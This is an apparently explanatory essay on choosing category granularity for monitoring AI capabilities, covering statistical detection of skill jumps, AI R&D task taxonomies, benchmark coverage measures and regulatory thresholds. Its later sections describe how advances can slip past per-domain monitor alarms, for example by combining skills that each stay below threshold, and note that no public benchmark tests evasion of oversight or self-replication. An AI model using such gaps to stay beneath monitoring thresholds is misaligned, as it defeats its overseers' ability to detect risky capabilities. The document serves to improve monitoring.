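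Experiments on the models themselves could provide stronger evidence. AI researchers can come much closer to improving one ability in isolation in a model than psychologists can in a person. They could train a model to count objects in photographs, then test it on other tasks. If it also became better at reading charts and judging distances, but not at logic puzzles, "visual processing" would describe something real in that model. If it improved only at counting, or at a mixture of tasks that no psychologist would have grouped together, a monitor would need different categories. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on later generations of models, because a new training method could change which abilities improve together.

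## How fine the categories should be

A broad domain has many test items behind each score, but averaging them can hide a large improvement in one skill. A narrow domain shows that improvement more clearly, but it may have too few items to tell real progress from luck.

### A jump in 100 of 1,000 items

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and an older model has a 40% chance of getting each one right. Its successor has a 90% chance on 100 of the items, which all test one skill, and still has a 40% chance on the other 900. The expected overall score rises from 40% to 45%.

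The monitor sees only one set of answers from each model, and those depend partly on luck. The *standard error* measures how much the difference between two scores would typically vary by chance. If each score comes from $n$ independent items and the models' chances of success are $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the 100 improved items, this gives 5.7 percentage points, so the rise of 50 points is 8.7 standard errors.

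If nothing has changed, a difference of more than about two standard errors will occur by chance only 5% of the time. But a monitor who applies that cutoff to 100 domains should expect about five false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires a higher cutoff, about 2.8 standard errors for ten domains and 3.5 for a hundred.

| Division of the items | Items per domain | Rise in each affected domain | Rise in standard errors | Cutoff |
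|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 1,000 | 5 points | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Ten domains, one holding all the improved items | 100 | 50 points | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| A hundred domains, ten holding all the improved items | 10 | 50 points | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Ten domains, each holding a tenth of the improved items | 100 | 5 points | 0.7 | 2.8 |

The overall score barely shows that the new model is better, and it doesn't show where. Ten well-placed domains show both. With a hundred domains, a typical affected domain falls short of the cutoff. About two of the ten affected domains would probably pass it by luck, and the monitor might then conclude that the improvement was much narrower than it was. To have an 80% chance of detecting the jump in any given affected domain, the monitor would need about 25 items per domain, or 2,500 in all.

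The last row has the same number of domains as the second but gives a far worse result. Suppose the improved skill is debugging and the domains are programming languages. The score for every language then rises by five points, which looks like slight general progress or none. Where the boundaries fall can therefore matter more than the number of domains.

A monitor can't solve this by drawing the boundaries after seeing the results. If two models both had a 40% chance of answering each item correctly, about 240 of the 1,000 items would still go from wrong to right by luck. Anyone who picked 100 of those and called them a domain could report a rise from 0% to 100%.

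Choosing a tree of categories in advance avoids much of the difficulty. If the ten affected narrow domains already belonged to one broader category, their combined score would show the full 8.7 standard errors. The monitor could raise alarms based on the broader categories and keep the narrow labels for later study.

Real tests are more complicated than this example. Two models often succeed on the same items, and comparing them item by item then reduces the noise. Items that share a text or topic can increase it, because a model may get them all right or all wrong. Still, the example shows roughly how little a small category can reveal. OpenAI's GDPval, for instance, has only 30 tasks per occupation. If each task were marked simply right or wrong, a rise from 40% to 60% in one occupation would be about 1.6 standard errors.

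### Sixty tasks instead of fifteen

Epoch AI needed narrower categories to track how much of AI research AI can do. O*NET has several layers of detail, but Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that even the individual tasks are too vague for this purpose. The closest occupation, computer and information research scientist, has 15 tasks. The first is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does.

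Epoch AI wrote its own list of over sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning, a technology website, gives the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has subcategories. The three under Run are operating the hardware, keeping released models working reliably, and "Monitoring runs", which includes repairing a failed training run.

Epoch AI split a task when its parts could plausibly be automated at very different times. It also used finer divisions for work that requires research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do such work. It considered grouping tasks by stage of model development instead, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared in several stages.

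The splitting rule is good because it puts boundaries where progress is likely to differ. In the worked example, it would separate debugging from other programming rather than Python from Java. However, it relies on predictions about automation, which the list is supposed to help people make. If Epoch AI wrongly expects two tasks to be automated together, putting them in one category will hide the difference.

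There is some evidence that the parts of AI research do differ this much. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, includes its main contributors' ratings of how independently AI worked at each stage. They rated running experiments and deploying models at level 4, where AI works alone toward goals people set, and designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm at level 2, where AI follows procedures people specify. A single rating of 3 for "AI research" would have described neither. These ratings are opinions from one project, but the gap is too large for a monitor to ignore.

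Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts under close direction, and at level 4 it leads and a person supervises. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective.

AI companies have begun to use the list. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reports success rates for Epoch AI's task categories, but not automation levels.

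A single percentage such as Anthropic's loses much of the benefit of a detailed list. Suppose a company has 20 lines of research, each with ten equally large tasks, and AI leads 52 of the 200 tasks, or 26%. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, leaving people heavily involved throughout. Or it might lead all ten tasks in five lines and two tasks elsewhere, leaving people with only a supervisory role in a quarter of the company's research. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, want companies to report a level for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. Flagging those lines requires grouping the tasks by line of research as well as by type, which dividing the types more finely would not do.

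A detailed list can also leave out something important. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's list includes deciding which experiment to run next, but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. A detailed list may also contain tasks that AI never needs to do. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo summarizing results, which AI systems might not need if they can communicate in other ways. AI could then take over all of AI research without the share of automated tasks ever reaching 100%.

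Writing sixty categories is also much easier than testing them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track the automation of AI research, notes that existing tests mostly cover software engineering. It adds that separate results for different types of task could show whether AI is helping safety research as much as research that makes models more capable. No overall score could show this, which is a good reason to pay for more tests.

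### Whether progress comes in jumps

Narrow categories are most useful if AI progress comes suddenly and in particular skills. If most skills improve gradually and together, tracking a few broad domains will show nearly the same trends with much less effort.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using 6,648 O*NET tasks. They call sudden, local progress "crashing waves" and gradual, broad progress "rising tides". They had GPT-4 select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, wrote up to two examples of each task, and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with relevant work experience rated the answers more than 60,000 times on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. Across all the models, 60% of the answers scored 7 or higher.

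The researchers then estimated how the chance of success, $p$, changes with $T$, the time a person needs for the task:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T$$

The slope $\beta$ was −0.27, so a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length should succeed on about 53% of tasks that take ten times as long. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, had found a much steeper relationship in research and software tasks. Mertens and colleagues put METR's slope at −1.08 on the same measure, which would lower the success rate from 60% to 34% for the same increase in length.

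If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, a model can quickly go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at tasks just beyond its reach, so a monitor should track short and long tasks separately. If the slope is flat, tasks of all lengths improve by similar amounts. Mertens and colleagues found the second pattern when they compared the leading models of 2023 and 2024 with those of 2025. Success rates rose, but the slope barely changed (−0.27 and −0.28). Larger models, however, had a bigger advantage over smaller ones on short tasks than on long ones. Dividing tasks by length would therefore add little to a chart of progress over time, but it would help someone choosing between a large model and a small one.

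Newer models brought broadly similar gains across O*NET's 22 job families, such as management and legal work, with a few exceptions. This suggests that a handful of domains would be enough to follow general progress in text-based office work.

Results for individual job families need care, because some have far fewer ratings than others:

| Job family | Ratings | Usable without edits | Slope | Standard error of slope |
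|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 175 | 68.0% | 0.21 | 0.43 |

The slopes for legal and computing work differ by only about 1.7 standard errors, so the two kinds of work may well follow the same pattern. Taken literally, the positive slope for legal work would mean that models do slightly better on longer legal tasks.

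Apparent differences between narrow categories can shrink with more data, as they did in this study. Mertens and colleagues released the first version in March 2026, with just over 17,000 ratings of more than 3,000 tasks. Among the job families with clearly negative slopes, the steepest was −0.93. By July, with more than three times as many ratings, the steepest was −0.39. The overall slope had changed much less, from −0.31 to −0.27. A monitor who had redesigned a taxonomy around the March results for job families would probably have been responding to noise.

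These findings don't rule out sudden jumps in particular skills. The study has only about nine ratings per task, spread over several models, which is too few to track any one task over time. A job family could improve steadily while a few of its tasks went from impossible to easy. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer, so the study leaves out most of the work agents do with files and software. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

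The contrast with METR may come partly from the type of task. Mertens and colleagues suggest that software tasks with definite right answers behave differently from the more open-ended work in their survey. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose by more than 90 points in 14 months, while success rates on the survey's tasks rose by only 8 to 10 points a year. A few broad domains may suit an economist who studies office work, but someone who monitors mathematics or hacking will probably need finer ones.

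### Tasks that combine different kinds of work

Some categories need splitting because they combine work that faces different obstacles. O*NET treats "diagnose and repair heating systems" as one task. An AI system could help with the diagnosis from a photograph or a list of symptoms, but the repair requires a person or machine to handle the parts. One rating for both will be too low for the diagnosis or too high for the repair.

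*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) uses O*NET's links between tasks and detailed work activities to split tasks that combine several activities. This turns 18,796 tasks into 23,850 units. Three language models rate each unit from 0 to 4 on the reasoning it requires, its physical difficulty and how much rules restrict AI assistance. Diagnosing a heating system gets a 2 for reasoning and a 0 for physical difficulty, while repairing it gets a 1 and a 3.

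The method works less well for a chiropractor's task of diagnosing health problems. It splits the task into gathering information from the patient's history, examining the patient and making the diagnosis. The examination and the diagnosis get identical ratings, including a 3 for physical difficulty, although a diagnosis from notes and x-rays wouldn't require touching anyone. Separating the two therefore adds no information, either because the raters kept thinking of the whole task or because the activity's description was still too broad.

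The number of units also depends heavily on the splitting method. Cai and colleagues separated the verbs and objects in the same database and got 40,825 pairs. Neither number is the true number of tasks in the economy. Epoch AI's rule would split a task only if its parts might be automated at different times, so it would keep the two halves of the heating task separate but leave many other tasks whole.

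Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga find a wider reach for AI than Eloundou, Manning and colleagues did. They attribute the difference to splitting tasks, more capable AI, more information about each occupation and better models as raters. They don't measure how much splitting contributes, so their total is weak evidence for using finer tasks. The heating example is more convincing, because the same AI system could clearly help with one part and not the other.

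Finer rating scales also give raters more to disagree about, because each extra level adds a boundary. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ran their whole procedure three times on 420 tasks. On average, two runs agreed on 75.0% of ratings before the models saw each other's reasoning and 90.8% afterward, though some of that increase could come from models conforming to one another.

In the full set of tasks, 47% of the disputes over reasoning were about whether a task was level 1 (following a procedure) or level 2 (using judgment in context). Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga aren't very worried about this, because they think current AI can help substantially at both levels. Merging the two levels would therefore remove almost half of these disputes and lose little in a snapshot of today's AI.

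The same merger could lose a lot of information when the goal is to track progress over time. In digital work without professional or legal barriers to using AI, tasks up to level 1 account for 16.2% of US working time, and adding level 2 raises this to 40.2%. A monitor who merged the levels couldn't show AI moving from the smaller share to the larger one. The boundary is worth keeping while AI is near it, and matters much less once AI has clearly passed it.

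A monitor can also record results at a fine level and report them at a broader one. _The O*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents_ groups 8,372 O*NET task statements into 18 work activities, such as analysis and administration, which it presents as a middle level between an agent's narrow skills and whole occupations. The activities average 465 task statements each, so they are too broad to show which tasks AI can do, but 18 scores are much easier to read than 8,372.

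### Cutting fourteen abilities to four

Regulators have a reason to use even fewer domains, because each one adds tests for companies to run. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, someone has to decide which models are general enough to count as "general-purpose". *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a method for deciding this.

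They start with the 14 abilities that Tolan and colleagues used and keep the four they consider most relevant:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualization, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The framework measures these on ADeLe's scales. The regulator then either averages the results and compares the average with a threshold, or counts how many domains individually pass the threshold.

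Burden and colleagues tested how much these choices matter, using 15 models from 2024 and earlier and a few small ones from early 2025. They compared the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, the geometric mean and the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses even more than the geometric mean does. These are the numbers of models that would qualify, according to the averages they report:

| Threshold | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
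|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| 3.5 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| 4.0 | 4 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| 4.5 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The type of average makes no difference at these thresholds, but raising the threshold from 3.5 to 4.0 halves the number of models that qualify. Burden and colleagues say a threshold of 4.0 captures models people would intuitively call general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o's arithmetic mean in their results is 3.90, which is below that threshold.

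The averages agree because these models had fairly even abilities. They would differ for a model with uneven abilities, such as one that scores 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 4.0, its geometric mean is 3.3 and its harmonic mean is 2.5. With a threshold of 4.0, the model would qualify only under the arithmetic mean.

The same issue arises in deciding how many domains a model must pass. The model with three 5s would qualify if it had to pass three domains out of four, as Burden and colleagues suggest, but not if it had to pass all four. They found that when models must pass every domain, the number that qualify falls quickly as the threshold rises, and that changing the required number of domains by one can change whether several models qualify.

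Their test of this rule used six scores instead of four, because they scored comprehension separately from expression, and logical reasoning separately from quantitative reasoning. A model could pass on three of the six scores while being strong in only two of the four original domains. A regulator who splits a domain without changing the pass rule gives that domain more weight.

The sensitivity tests don't cover the choice that matters most for granularity, the selection of four abilities out of 14. Burden and colleagues accept that other selections would be defensible, and theirs omits planning, memory and social understanding, among others. A model that does well in all four domains is probably useful for many things, so their selection may be acceptable for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

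### Finding the right level

Monitors could settle much of this with data they already collect. They would label each item as finely as they can, then check whether the narrow categories really improve at different rates. Some variation will always come from luck, but they can estimate it and subtract it:

$$\text{real variance} = \text{observed variance} - \text{variance expected by chance}$$

In the example with a hundred domains of ten items each, the measured gains would have a standard deviation of about 26 points. If every domain had really improved by the same five points, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 22, and one as high as 26 would occur less than 1% of the time. The monitor could therefore learn that progress was uneven, even though most of the affected domains were too small to pass the cutoff individually.

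The monitor would then test whether the narrow categories predict anything the broad domain doesn't. It would randomly split each category's items in half, calculate the gain between two models on one half, and use it to predict the gain on the other. If the broad domain's gain predicts the gain on the second half just as well, the narrow category isn't worth reporting separately. Repeating the test over several generations of models would guard against building a taxonomy around one unusual release. ADeLe's results suggest that many fine distinctions would fail this test, since 18 scales predicted success on unseen benchmarks hardly better than 11 did.

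Prediction shouldn't be the only criterion, because two capabilities that improve together may still require different responses. Anthropic, for example, sets separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. A monitor should keep such categories separate and give them enough items to support a decision, even if that means fewer categories elsewhere.

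## How the choice of categories changes measured coverage

After choosing categories, a monitor will want to know how many of them existing tests reach. The answer can vary widely even for a single benchmark. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, built a benchmark of 615 questions from 238 business school cases and matched each question to three layers of O*NET's work activities. Together with the benchmark's own headings, this gives four coverage figures for the same questions:

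| Categories | Reached | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own business disciplines | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| General work activities | 24 | 41 | 58.5% |
| Intermediate work activities | 55 | 332 | 16.6% |
| Detailed work activities | 108 | Over 2,000 | About 5% |

Depending on the categories used, one could accurately say that the benchmark's coverage is complete or that it misses about 95% of work activities. The 100% figure is the least informative, because designers who write the headings for their own tests will have a test under every heading. The other figures fall as the categories get narrower, because one question is enough to cover a broad activity but leaves most of the narrow activities within it untested.

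### Job families and work activities

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, analyzed 43 AI agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They built two taxonomies from O*NET. One divides work by domain, starting with 23 job families. The other divides it by skill, with layers of 4, 9 and 41 work activities, such as getting information. GPT-5 read the instructions for each sampled task and listed every part of both taxonomies that the task fit. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domain taxonomy and 85.4% of the skill taxonomy.

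These percentages equal 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 activities. The domain figures for all 43 individual benchmarks are also multiples of 1/23, so Wang and colleagues evidently counted job families, although their formula refers to complete paths down to the narrowest category. They state no minimum number of tasks, so one task appears to be enough to count a whole family, with all its occupations, as covered. If they had used the top layer of the skill taxonomy instead, skill coverage would have been 100%, because the tests reach all four of its categories.

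Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two figures to skills that recur across jobs. A task set in an accounting firm might require an agent to find records, analyze them and write to a colleague, which would cover three activities but perhaps only one job family. About a third of the tasks they mapped involve four or more skills.

The tests are spread unevenly, which neither figure shows. Most of the effort goes into computing and mathematics, which Wang and colleagues count as 7.6% of US employment. Legal work is 70% digital by their estimate, so agents could in principle do much of it, but it makes up only 0.3% of the 19,179 mapped examples, or about 58. (An example that fits several domains apparently counts once for each, since the sample contained only 10,288 tasks.) Management is 88% digital and makes up 1.4% of the examples. Yet legal work and management each count as much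 as computing in the 56.5% figure. Wang and colleagues warn that a task can be relevant to a kind of work without representing what people in it really do.

Two features of the method could also shift the figures slightly. To save money, the researchers stopped sampling a large benchmark once new tasks added little coverage. They reshuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and found that the order didn't matter much, but this can't show whether the roughly 62,000 unsampled tasks would have covered another family. Human reviewers also agreed with only about 90% of GPT-5's labels. If one task is enough to count a family as covered, a single wrong label can add a family, worth 4.3 percentage points. Requiring even ten tasks per family would make a false addition much less likely.

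### How many occupations there are to cover

Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GDPval reaches 11 of the 23 job families, as many as any of the 43 benchmarks. But it has tasks for only 44 occupations, and researchers disagree about how many occupations there are.

| GDPval compared with | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 23 job families | 47.8% |
| 287 occupations in an earlier study of computer-related work | 15.3% |
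| 743 occupations that involve computer use, according to Wang and colleagues | 5.9% |
| 923 occupations with detailed O*NET data | 4.8% |
| All 1,016 O*NET occupations | 4.3% |

The 15.3% and 5.9% figures assume that all 44 occupations are on the lists of computer work. The list of 287 comes from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), by several of the same researchers, so even closely related studies can differ by more than a factor of two in how many occupations they list as computer work.

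That earlier study also weighted coverage differently. For each skill, it calculated the share of workers in occupations using that skill whose work is represented by the test tasks. A similar calculation based on wages would give GDPval far more than 4.3%, because its designers chose occupations for their high total pay. For a benchmark meant to track economically valuable digital work, the share of wages in digital occupations seems the fairest measure. The 47.8% is the least useful figure in the table, because a lawyer's task is only weak evidence about a court reporter's work.

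### More benchmarks, fewer activities

In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks into the same 41 general work activities to help banks choose language models. The benchmarks covered 24 activities, or 58.5%. Wang and colleagues had covered 35 with fewer than a tenth as many benchmarks. Patel and colleagues' 615 business questions also cover 24, as does GDPval alone in Wang and colleagues' analysis. A monitor therefore can't tell from the percentage alone whether it describes one benchmark or 452.

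Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests, since Wang and colleagues added benchmarks for social situations and physical work. But how the researchers assigned labels probably matters at least as much. Hudson labelled whole benchmarks by hand, according to the work each one mainly exercises, while GPT-5 listed every relevant activity for each task. GDPval appears in both studies, and Hudson lists its two versions under about ten activities, compared with the 24 that GPT-5 found. Both studies use the same layer of the same taxonomy, so most of this gap must come from different standards for when a test exercises an activity.

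Hudson also published the number of benchmarks for each activity, which makes it possible to try stricter definitions of coverage:

| Benchmarks required per activity | Activities covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 41 | 58.5% |
| 5 | 20 of 41 | 48.8% |
| 10 | 18 of 41 | 43.9% |
| 50 | 11 of 41 | 26.8% |

"Processing Information" has 328 benchmarks, while "Controlling Machines and Processes" has one. Even a large number can mislead. "Inspecting Equipment, Structures, or Materials" has 107 benchmarks, but they include tests of reading charts and scanned documents, which are weak evidence of whether a model could find a crack in a boiler. WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, appears under "Assisting and Caring for Others", where a safety researcher would be unlikely to look for it. It may be there because medicine and biological weapons draw on some of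 the same biology.

Hudson then linked the 41 activities to 38 areas of banking, such as payments, marketing and human resources. Under the most lenient rule, an area is covered if at least one of its activities has a benchmark. Applying this rule to Hudson's tables gives 37 of 38 areas (97.4%), all except human resources. If every activity in an area needs a benchmark, coverage falls to 24 of 38 (63.2%). The lenient rule includes the area for buildings, equipment and facilities, even though only one of its six activities, inspection, has any benchmarks. The other five include moving objects, operating vehicles and repairing machinery. Regrouping can therefore raise measured coverage from 58.5% of activities to 97.4% of areas without any new tests.

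Hudson keeps the 17 untested activities in the taxonomy so that readers can see the gaps. Hudson also counts the available benchmarks separately from the models with results on them, and describes an area with many benchmarks but few results as having "many rulers, few measurements." The distinction matters for monitoring because a benchmark that nobody runs on new models counts toward coverage but provides no information about those models.

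### Testing against the EU's list

Work taxonomies leave out most of what regulators worry about, so *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmarks with 13 capabilities and nine propensities drawn from the lists in the EU Code of Practice. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each of 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with every capability or propensity it tests.

No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research. None tested whether AI systems collude or conflict with each other. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone can't provide the evidence the Code requires.

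The same labels give much higher coverage by the standard that Wang and colleagues seem to have used, which counts a category as covered if it has at least one question. By that standard, the six benchmarks cover 17 of the 22 categories (77.3%). Coverage falls to 12 categories (54.5%) with a minimum of 100 questions, and to six (27.3%) with a minimum of 1,000. The five categories that drop out at 100 include weapons (17 questions), offensive hacking (31) and autonomy (five). A developer could therefore describe these benchmarks as covering more than three quarters of the EU's list, even though they have few questions on some of its most dangerous categories.

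Prandi and colleagues also report coverage for the Code's four systemic risks, but here they use the word to mean the share of all questions in the six benchmarks that are filed under each risk, rather than the number of categories the tests reach. Adding 100,000 history questions would therefore lower coverage of cyberattacks from 0.8% to 0.5%, even if every question about cyberattacks remained.

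### How manipulation reached 88%

The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to which risk, so Prandi and colleagues made that link themselves. The last two columns of this table count only the capabilities closest to each risk:

| Risk | Questions filed under it | Share of all questions | Closest capabilities | Questions on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
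| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | 3,396 | 1.7% | Knowledge of these weapons | 17 |
| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 0.8% | Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Autonomy, self-reasoning, evading oversight, self-replication, AI research | 16 |

Manipulation appears to have excellent coverage because Prandi and colleagues placed hallucination (making up facts) and discriminatory bias under it, and these two propensities supply 160,889 of its questions. The grouping is understandable, since a manipulation campaign could use convincing falsehoods and exploit stereotypes. But most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Any factual question there can count because a wrong answer is a false statement, so even a question about the French Revolution can count as a test of harmful manipulation.

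Excluding hallucination and bias reduces coverage of manipulation from 88.2% to 5.6%. Most of the remaining questions are labelled as testing how a model handles several types of media, a label Prandi and colleagues themselves call misleading because the questions typically describe a picture or diagram in words. The 642 questions on manipulation, persuasion and deception make up 0.33% of the total, which is the relevant figure for a regulator who wants to know whether a model can change people's minds against their interests.

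The other three risks have the same problem on a smaller scale. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concern misalignment with human intent, and most of these are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. A model's knowledge of ethical theories is poor evidence of whether it will deceive its developer. A single category, disregard for the law, accounts for 85% of the questions on cyberattacks, and its 1,353 questions are also counted under weapons.

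### Double counting and weights

A question can also count several times within one risk, because Prandi and colleagues add up labels. Their figures for individual benchmarks add up to 202,655 propensity labels, more than the number of questions. (Their printed total, 200,788, omits two figures for one benchmark.) Counting each question once would lower the 88.2% for manipulation by about eight points at most, because the largest relevant category in each benchmark still gives about 80% of all questions. The decision to include hallucination and bias affects that figure far more.

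The labels for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard academic questions, look less reliable. Gemini gave 1,852 labels for hallucination, 1,852 for a tendency to use capabilities harmfully and 1,855 for unreliable performance. The nearly identical numbers suggest it attached all three labels to mostly the same questions. An ordinary question in mathematics or classics seems unlikely to reveal a tendency to cause harm, but these labels account for over half of the questions filed under weapons.

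Measured coverage also depends heavily on how the questions are weighted. If every question counts equally, 0.95% of the pool is labeled as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Prandi and colleagues also average the shares of the six benchmarks, so that large benchmarks don't dominate small ones, and this raises the figure to 12.35%. All of that comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where almost three quarters of the questions have the label, a share that is then divided by six. Weighting benchmarks equally is a reasonable way to study what their designers cared about, but it also lets one doubtful set of labels look like a substantial amount of testing.

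### What was in the pool

MMLU contributes 115,700 questions, or 59% of the pool. But *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark with 15,908 questions, of which 14,079 form the test. The other 99,792 in Prandi and colleagues' count are probably training questions that come with the data files. If so, about half the pool consists of questions that developers don't use to measure performance on MMLU. Removing them would leave the zeros at zero, but it could change every other percentage.

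The tests that Prandi and colleagues left out matter more. They excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks because these seemed to have little direct relevance to safety. Yet a model has to be good at coding to automate AI research or find security flaws. Their review also found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, none of which are among the six benchmarks.

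Hudson's list, compiled about a year later, includes several public tests that would fill some of the gaps. Cybench and CyberGym test hacking, and WMDP tests knowledge related to weapons. PaperBench asks models to reproduce AI research papers, and MLE-bench tests machine learning engineering. Adding these tests would give AI research some coverage, but self-replication might still have none, since no benchmark name on Hudson's list suggests a test of it.

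Prandi and colleagues anticipate this criticism. They chose benchmarks that developers often cite publicly, and they don't claim that no other safety tests exist. Their study is good evidence that these popular general benchmarks can't show compliance with the Code. It is much weaker evidence about public benchmarks as a whole, and it can't show what developers test in private.

The exact counts for rare categories are also uncertain. Gemini's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But if only 31 of 194,955 questions concern hacking, a sample of 597 would probably contain none of them, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about how many hacking questions Gemini missed. The true count could easily be 60 instead of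 31, but Gemini's error rate would have to be enormous for the full set of questions to include a serious test of hacking.

### What a coverage claim should state

A coverage claim should name the taxonomy, its version, who drew it up and which layer is being counted. It should give both the count and the percentage. "Thirteen of 23 job families" is much more informative than "56.5% of work domains" because it shows how broad each category is. A list of the categories without any tests takes only a little more space and is often the most useful part, since test designers can use it to decide where to work next.

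The claim should also include the weights and, whatever they are, separate coverage figures for dangerous categories, so that thousands of questions on bias can't make up for a lack of questions on weapons.

The minimum number of items per category should depend on what the monitor wants to learn. One item shows that somebody has tried to test a category, but detecting progress takes more, about 25 items per domain in the earlier example. A monitor who doesn't want to defend a single cutoff can publish coverage at several cutoffs, as in the tables above.

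The description of the test pool should list the benchmarks, the reasons others are missing, the date, and the number of recent models with results on each benchmark. It should also separate test questions from training questions. Readers need to know who assigned the labels and whether an item could receive more than one. If a language model assigned the labels, people should check a separate sample from each rare category, including items the model rejected, because an overall agreement rate mostly reflects the common categories.

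Finally, anyone reporting coverage should state whether the labels describe what a task involves or what its scoring checks. Wang and colleagues label tasks from their instructions, so a task that requires an agent to consult a colleague can count as covering communication even if only the finished code is scored. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) lists what a finished piece of work requires in three benchmarks and checks which requirements the scoring ignores. It classifies each omission as either an "evaluation gap" (a failure to check something) or a "scope boundary" (a limit on what the benchmark is meant to test). Its main analysis uses one public task from each benchmark, and it notes that analyzing all of GDPval this way would require a sample from each part of the benchmark. That is a lot of work, but without it a coverage figure may include activities that don't affect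 any score.

For manipulation, a claim that met these requirements might read: "One AI model labeled 642 of the 194,955 questions in six general benchmarks examined in 2025 as concerning manipulation, persuasion or deception. The total probably includes about 100,000 training questions, and none of the benchmarks is a specialized test of persuasion."

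## Which advances fall between categories

A good test in every category doesn't guarantee that a monitor will notice every important advance. Suppose a monitor tracks ten domains and sets an alarm in each, meaning a score that obliges somebody to investigate. An advance can get past all ten alarms in four ways:

- It combines several domains, and the score in each is still below its alarm.
- It belongs to no category on the list.
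- It raises a score under a heading that nobody treats as urgent.
- It appears only when several AI systems work together, and the tests examine one at a time.

### Combinations below the alarm

Breaking into a company's network might require finding a flaw in its software, writing a convincing message to an employee and planning the steps in between. Suppose a model succeeds at each of these half the time, its successor succeeds 80% of the time, and success at one doesn't affect the others. The chance of succeeding at all three is then

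$$\text{older model: } 0.5^3 = 12.5\% \qquad\qquad \text{newer model: } 0.8^3 = 51.2\%$$

If each alarm is set to go off at 85%, none goes off, although the newer model completes the break-in about four times as often. Lowering every threshold to 75% would catch this case, but it would also set off an alarm for a model that had improved at only one of the three and could still complete the whole break-in just 20% of the time.

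Testing combinations directly is more reliable, but there are a lot of them. Ten domains make

$$\binom{10}{2} = 45 \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{10}{3} = 120 \text{ triples.}$$

Detecting a large jump in one domain takes about 25 items. At 25 items each, the pairs of domains would need 1,125 items and the triples another 3,000.

Software testers have a partial answer to the same problem. A program with ten on-off settings has 1,024 possible configurations, which may be too many to test. *Pairwise coverage* requires only that the tests include all four on-off combinations of every pair of settings, which six well-chosen tests can do. The method works because many faults depend on one setting or two together, and fewer depend on three or more.

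A monitor could apply the idea by choosing tasks so that every pair of domains occurs together in at least one task. One way is to divide the ten domains into five couples and write a task for each combination of two couples, so that each task requires four domains. This produces ten tasks, which together cover all 45 pairs of domains and 40 of the 120 triples.

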